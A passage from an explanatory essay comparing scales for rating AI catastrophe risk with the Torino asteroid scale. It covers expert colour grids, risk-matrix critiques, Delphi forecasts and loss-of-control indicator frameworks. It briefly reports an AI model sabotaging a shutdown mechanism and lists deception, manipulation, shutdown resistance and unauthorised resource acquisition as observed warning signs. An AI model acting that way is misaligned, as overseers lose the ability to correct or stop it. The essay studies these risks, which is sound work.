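One way to reconcile the two is to count the end of all life as ten times worse than human extinction, mirroring the 0.1 weight for a collapse of civilization. AI would then rate 10 to 100 percent, which is red, while runaway nanotechnology, in the same column at 0.1 to 1 percent, would stay orange, and both would match the published colours. However, the paper never states such a factor. It allows experts to raise a colour for severity or urgency and leaves the details to future practice.

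Turchin and Denkenberger justify their rating of AI by saying that it is "widely recognized as the most serious X risk" (existential risk) and that an intelligence explosion could spread beyond Earth and prevent other civilizations from arising. They also let experts use a colour when the probability is unknown, and AI is their example of a risk that people could agree to call red. Readers cannot tell from the colours alone that the green rating for asteroids is based on crater counts, while the red rating for AI is based on agreement.

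That agreement was incomplete even within the special issue. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote a paper in it by Aicardi and colleagues, who called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and a distraction from the social problems caused by more specialised systems. Their claim that it was premature looks much weaker now, because AI has advanced enormously since 2018. But the disagreement shows that a different panel of experts could have chosen a different colour at the time.

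Turchin and Denkenberger knew of no purple risks. They wrote that AI would become one if people could be "sure that Strong AI will appear in the next 100 years" and that it "would probably be negative". This condition fits poorly with the rest of the scale, which puts a better-than-even chance of disaster within a century in the red interval and reserves purple for a catastrophe that has begun or could begin at any moment. As written, the condition would call for putting the economy on a war footing now in response to a confident forecast of disaster in 2110.

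### Where AI and climate change belong

Readers questioned the placement of individual risks when Turchin and Denkenberger presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*. One asked why the picture in the post showed AI killing only humans. He suggested that an AI with a task to finish by a deadline might use up every resource on Earth and then run out of energy itself, leaving nothing alive. AI had been put in the column for human extinction by mistake during a redesign, and Turchin and Denkenberger moved it back.

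The reader also wondered whether AI belonged in the column for the whole universe, especially if humans are its only civilization. The authors answered that an AI from Earth could destroy young civilizations, but that mature ones would have their own AI to stop it. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself that would spread at the speed of light, had to rank as worse because it would spare nobody. AI's position on this grid therefore depends partly on what one believes about alien civilizations, whereas an asteroid's position on the Torino chart depends on its measured brightness and speed.

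Another reader thought some kind of global warming was likely to be a problem in the next 100 years and asked for a narrower label, such as "runaway climate change". The authors agreed that there were two kinds of warming. They accepted that a rise of 2 to 6 degrees might kill very many people in total, but wanted a global catastrophe to be something like a single event, because otherwise cancer would count too. A third contributor proposed leaving out climate change and rating the famines it might cause.

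The restriction to single events makes the scale easier to use, but it leaves out gradual disasters. Liu, Lauta and Maas, who also contributed to the special issue, had warned of "boring apocalypses", in which civilization declines slowly from many connected causes. The same gap affects AI ratings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that existential catastrophe has several different endpoints, which cannot be ranked on a single scale of damage. One of them is permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Turchin and Denkenberger built their scale around extinction because they considered lost human potential impossible to measure, so their grid has no column for a world in which AI rules and everyone lives.

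### A colour that comes with a policy

Because the scale attaches a level of action to each colour, anyone who accepts that AI is red also accepts, in theory, that it warrants rationing and command regulation. Those are political choices, and people who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about what prevention should cost, who should pay and whether a given measure would work. The paper does not explain how rationing, which might make sense in a war economy, would prevent an AI catastrophe. Tonn and Stiefel had at least kept the ethical question visible by setting the actions against different views of what present generations owe future ones.

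Turchin and Denkenberger defend the link between colour and action in their forum post. They write that for AI the probability is unknown "but the required levels of prevention action are known", and that the action needed depends little on the exact probability. Their paper gives the example of an asteroid, which would need nearly the same response whether its chance of impact was 5 or 25 percent.

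This defence works for disputes within an interval. A government that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 percent would have reason to do much the same as one that put it at 60. But 5 and 25 percent, the figures in their own example, fall on opposite sides of the line between orange and red, where the prescribed response changes from a Manhattan Project to rationing. The disagreement over AI is far wider than that. The reasoning can also become circular. If experts choose red because they think drastic action is needed, they can't then cite the red rating as a reason for it.

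When Turchin and Denkenberger posted the same text on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked who would use the scale. He preferred the grid to the colours, which he thought might be too simple even for a curious layman. He also thought the important conversations were happening at a more technical level, in bodies such as the US defence and homeland security departments, where a ranking of possible interventions would help more. The reply was that the United Nations would eventually set up a committee on global risks, which would use the scale much as other organisations use theirs for hurricanes and volcanoes.

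### Dorigo's index from 0 to 10

Dorigo proposed "a Torino scale for AI" on the website Science 2.0 after signing the 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. He wanted to start a discussion about which threats deserve the most study. Because his scale rates particular threats instead of giving all of AI a single colour, it can distinguish a risk to schools from a risk to humanity.

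He sorts likelihood into five bands: up to 0.01 percent, then up to 1, 10 and 50 percent, and anything above that. Severity has three levels. Low means harm confined to a region, system or topic, medium means major disruption to society, and high means a threat to humanity's existence. He then considers seven threats over 10 years, 30 years and the longer term:

1. AI that predicts stock prices so well that it disrupts the markets
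2. Lasting loss of trust in news, and manipulation of public opinion
3. Social disruption from the automation of jobs
4. Harmful effects of freely available AI tools, such as cheating at school
5. AI-powered armies and weapons
6. Handing control of critical systems to algorithms
7. A superintelligence whose goals conflict with humanity's

Some of these ratings fall over time. Dorigo considered the loss of trust in news practically certain when he wrote, but expected countermeasures to become widespread. He thought the danger from automated control of critical systems would shrink as engineers got better at testing them.

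Dorigo's index runs from 0 to 4 for threats of low severity and from 4 to 8 for medium severity. An existential threat scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01 percent and 9 if it is lower. Probability makes almost no difference at the top of the scale. A 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction scores 10, the same as near-certainty, and a one-in-a-billion chance scores 9, higher than a major social disruption that is already happening. The index does not rank threats by the product of likelihood and severity, although Dorigo had said that the threats with the highest product are the ones to study most.

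The Torino scale rates improbable disasters much lower than the AI scale does. An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs would be at level 1, a routine discovery, if it had a one-in-ten-million chance of impact. An AI threat of the same probability and comparable severity would score 9. At a probability of one in a thousand, the asteroid would reach level 6 and the AI threat 10. Astronomers would give the asteroid a 10 only once the impact was practically certain.

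The score therefore depends mostly on the choice of severity level. Dorigo rated the severity of AI weapons as medium to high and their likelihood as low, then medium, then high over the three periods. They could score no more than 8 if their severity were counted as medium, but would score 10 in all three periods if it were counted as high.

He acknowledged these weaknesses, calling his likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and warning that the values "cannot be the basis of motivated decisions", such as how to divide money between threats. He noted that the Torino scale has a precise purpose, to identify which asteroid to watch, while the purpose of an AI version is less clear. He hoped that people who disputed his numbers would have to explain their own.

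### Later scales

Neither scale seems to have been revised, and no government or AI company appears to use one. In 2023 Denkenberger commented on an article by Boyd and Wilson (2023), suggesting his grid as related work. The article criticises using such grids in national risk assessments. Boyd and Wilson plotted six invented risks and found two close together in the highest-priority corner, although one would kill twenty times as many people on average as the other. They recommend dropping the coloured grid and ranking risks by expected harm, after public agreement on the scenarios, the time period and the value of future lives. Varying such assumptions changed the order of priority in seven of their eight analyses.

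Newer scales for AI mostly rate severity alone. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels of harm, whose upper limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers. The formula gives limits of roughly 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths for the first five. Every catastrophe on the Turchin–Denkenberger scale, which begins at about a billion deaths, would fall in the sixth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. Its 272 experts used five severity levels, the highest of which covers everything from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence.

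MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* also has five levels, but it rates individual past incidents. That makes it closer to the Richter scale than to the Torino scale, and it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. For future risks, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which a group of AI models estimates the chance of various catastrophes. The dashboard shows plain probabilities, the format that Turchin and Denkenberger had set out to replace.

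## Can AI risk be rated as an asteroid is?

AI risk ratings cannot work as asteroid ratings do, because they rest on judgement and new evidence does little to settle disagreements about them. Some of the difficulty also comes from faults in risk matrices that are unrelated to AI, which scales built on those matrices tend to share.

### The trouble with coloured grids

The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. It showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent.

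For example, suppose a grid divides probability at 50 percent and deaths at 500,000, with a maximum of one million deaths. A risk is green if each value is below its dividing line, yellow if one is above, and red if both are above.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Colour | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 300,000 | Green | 135,000 |
| B | 60% | 150,000 | Yellow | 90,000 |
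| C | 95% | 490,000 | Yellow | 465,500 |
| D | 51% | 1,000 | Yellow | 510 |

C and D have the same colour, although C would kill about 900 times as many people on average. A is rated lower than B but has a higher expected death toll.

Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the severe risks are unlikely and the likely ones are mild. In the example, the probability and the death toll, as a share of a million, add up to 0.75 for both A and B. If every risk on the list fitted that pattern, every green risk would have a higher expected toll than every yellow one. Anyone who used colour to pick the worse of a green risk and a yellow one would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Lists that mix likely, mild risks with unlikely, severe ones are quite common, as the management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out, and asteroids are an obvious case.

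The Torino scale can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. An eight-megaton asteroid with a 1.1 percent chance of impact is at level 3. A thousand-megaton asteroid with a 0.9 percent chance is at level 2, although its probability times its energy is about a hundred times greater. Dorigo's AI index can make larger errors. It ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, which amounts to only about eight expected deaths among people now alive, above a smaller disaster that is certain to kill millions. Turchin and Denkenberger mostly avoid such reversals by converting each risk to a chance of extinction, but two risks rated orange can still differ a hundredfold.

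Cox also objected that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge the categories for themselves, and that nobody can allocate money well from the ratings alone. The second objection is a problem for a scale that ties each colour to a level of spending.

Cox concluded that people should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Consultants who run risk workshops reply that a matrix prompts discussion, makes priorities more consistent and presents a lot of data at a glance. They add that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. Clear definitions also help, such as those in Britain's National Risk Register, which ties each likelihood category to a range of probabilities.

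Cox also required, as a minimum, that every risk in the top colour be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Measured by probability times energy, the Torino scale just about meets this standard for impacts up to the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. That may be enough for a public scale, which is mainly meant to separate routine risks from alarming ones. For AI, deciding what to put into the grid is a harder problem.

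### Calculated and judged probabilities

A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events or from a reliable model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have both for asteroid impacts but neither for AI risk, so their AI risk probabilities are only "feelings dressed up as numbers".

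Estimates of AI risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 0.38 percent.

A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right about unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would outscore the second.

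The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked about a much nearer date, 2030. Between September and November 2025, its experts answered up to three rounds of questions about 24 AI risks. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations to reduce the risks.

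The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
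| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance.

The confidence intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, so a narrow interval does not mean the experts agreed. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for unprecedented risks such as dangerous capabilities. The panel may also have leaned towards high estimates. Some members had volunteered, everyone rated their own specialities, and earlier research found that such experts often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than superforecasters do.

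These results don't translate into a colour on the Turchin–Denkenberger scale because the study counted a disaster as catastrophic if it killed over a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, so a purely financial disaster could qualify.

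The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities could therefore be almost any colour:

- If every such catastrophe meant extinction, the risk would be red.
- If every one killed a billion people, Turchin and Denkenberger's multiplier of 0.01 would give a 0.2 percent chance of extinction, which is orange.
- If only one in a hundred killed a billion people, the result would be 0.002 percent, which is yellow.

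If the rate stayed constant for a century instead of five years, the starting figure would rise to 99 percent, but all three colours would stay the same. The definition of catastrophe matters far more. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends such numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement scenario planning. This defence works well for forecasts for 2030, which people will be able to check, but less well for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to basing public policy on the numbers, but a government that does nothing about AI is also acting on an estimate, even if nobody has written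 it down.

### What new evidence does

While the asteroid 2024 YR4 was in the news, NASA's and ESA's software independently recalculated its chance of impact "in full view of the press and public", according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*. Anyone who doubted the number could wait for better observations to test it.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason why AI estimates do not converge like this. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between theories only to the extent that it is more likely under one than another. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 50 percent, and a year passes without one. If such a year was equally likely whether AI eventually ends in disaster or ends well, both people should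 keep their original estimates.

Some evidence may even widen disagreement about the risk. The essay's example is a new model that finds many unknown software flaws. One person might take this as proof of a dangerous capability, and another as a chance to repair the flaws.

A commenter objected that people on a planet that had never been hit could still use physics to work out what an approaching moon-sized object would do. The commenter argued that people likewise already know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics that bears on AI. The author agreed about the planet, where everyone accepts the mechanism, but replied that the mechanism is in dispute for AI, and that more data helps only if the competing theories make different predictions.

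That is a real difference, but the essay overstates it by assuming that the theories agree about everything observed so far. Some people who worry about AI expected models to resist being switched off, and others doubted it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that Palisade Research then found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. A result like this should shift the doubters' views at least a little, though it can't bring the estimates together as another week of telescope data can. The essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on early signs that both would interpret the same way.

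### Ratings that change the risk

An AI risk rating could change the behaviour it describes, whereas an asteroid's orbit is unaffected by the rating astronomers publish. A red rating might persuade governments to impose safety rules, or it might persuade a company's rivals that the technology is powerful enough to race for. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on a paper by the economist Charles Jones, warns that if the United States restrained its AI development, other countries might respond in ways that increase the risk.

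Raters can allow for this by stating their assumptions, as astronomers do when they calculate an impact probability as if nobody will deflect the asteroid. The Delphi study attempted this with two scenarios, and experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points between them. However, the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The effect of mitigation is easier to predict for an asteroid, because engineers can calculate how far a given push would move it.

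Success would also be hard to recognise. If a red rating led to rules that prevented a disaster, the rating would look much like a false alarm.

### What the 1 percent rule would mean for AI

If IAWN's 1 percent warning threshold for asteroids over 10 metres applied to AI, every risk in the Delphi study would warrant a warning, even with mitigations in place. The AI experts' median forecast of a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 would also warrant one. The superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 percent would not, even though extinction would be far worse than the impact of a 10-metre asteroid.

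Chevalier mentions that 2024 YR4's impact probability peaked at 3 percent, but she compares government spending on asteroid and AI risk and does not apply the notification rule. By her rough calculation, American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do this work, so public opposition does not explain the low spending. One explanation she considers is that people struggle to understand small probabilities. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, where the probability is also subjective.

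A permanent warning about AI could be justified. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, describes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. But the asteroid rule is useful because astronomers rarely have to invoke it. If an AI warning had begun years ago and never ended, governments could not use it to tell whether the danger had risen since last month. Someone would also have to decide whose estimate counts, since AI has no equivalent of the three centres that check one another's orbit calculations.

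### Rating events and warning signs

The alternative is to rate what has already happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, propose a colour-coded scale for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. They borrowed the method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed signs of an approaching threat. Their seven indicators include deception, manipulation, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The table summarises their levels.

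| Level | Colour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No signs in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Green | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in use |
| 3 | Orange | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Red | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
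| 5 | Black | Control has failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues name terrorism alerts, military readiness levels and pandemic phases as the models for their scale, though its first five colours are those of the Torino scale. They take no position on today's level, but they write that all seven indicators have appeared in systems in use as well as in experiments, which rules out levels 0 and 1 by their own definitions.

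People can check inputs of this kind, so two analysts who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that a model disabled a shutdown script. However, the level gives no probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a priority, but a yellow or orange rating doesn't show whether the chance is above or below 5 percent. The warning may also come late, since by level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere. Research findings alone can justify level 2, so the rating may rise simply because more people are looking.

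Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, address a narrower question, when one country's AI incident should become an international matter. Their framework has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. AI helped cause the incident.
2. The incident is not of an excluded kind, such as military use.
3. It calls for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. Examples are help with a biological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and a developer's loss of control.
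4. It shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor treats them as one.
5. The harm is severe.
6. Containing it requires several countries.
7. Irreversible damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share.

The framework is used to decide whether to escalate an incident, issue an alert or discard it. Gomez and colleagues tried it on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was among the discarded cases, and a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent led only to an alert.

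Harms that build up slowly were harder to classify. One example was sexual deepfakes, which a chatbot produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Another was the roughly 500,000 people a week who show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. The assessors escalated both under the framework once they grouped the individual cases. But neither reached the required severity in any single category of the numerical scale, so the result depended on the assessors' judgement.

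Existing laws would miss more. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, a safety law for the largest AI developers, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to contain the theft. They prefer the World Health Organization's approach, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

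Ongoing harms would also keep the alarm on permanently, because they would meet the criteria every day. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerated level and reacting to abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. An AI version of the 1 percent rule could likewise issue a warning when estimates or incidents rise sharply. Tracking incidents would still require data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, note that some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them.

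### How the public hears a 10 percent chance

In September 2026, many people encountered AI risk estimates for the first time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

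Inside an AI laboratory, that number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but people outside heard a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some experts who estimate its probability mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

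The episode shows that a bare percentage can get enormous attention, which readers of Turchin and Denkenberger's case against such figures might not expect. It is less clear whether the post changed what people believe, because views measure only how widely it was seen, and many who shared it may already have been alarmed. Some politicians responded. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". But Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before most of them heard about extinction, so it would be hard to attribute a further fall in AI's popularity to the warnings.
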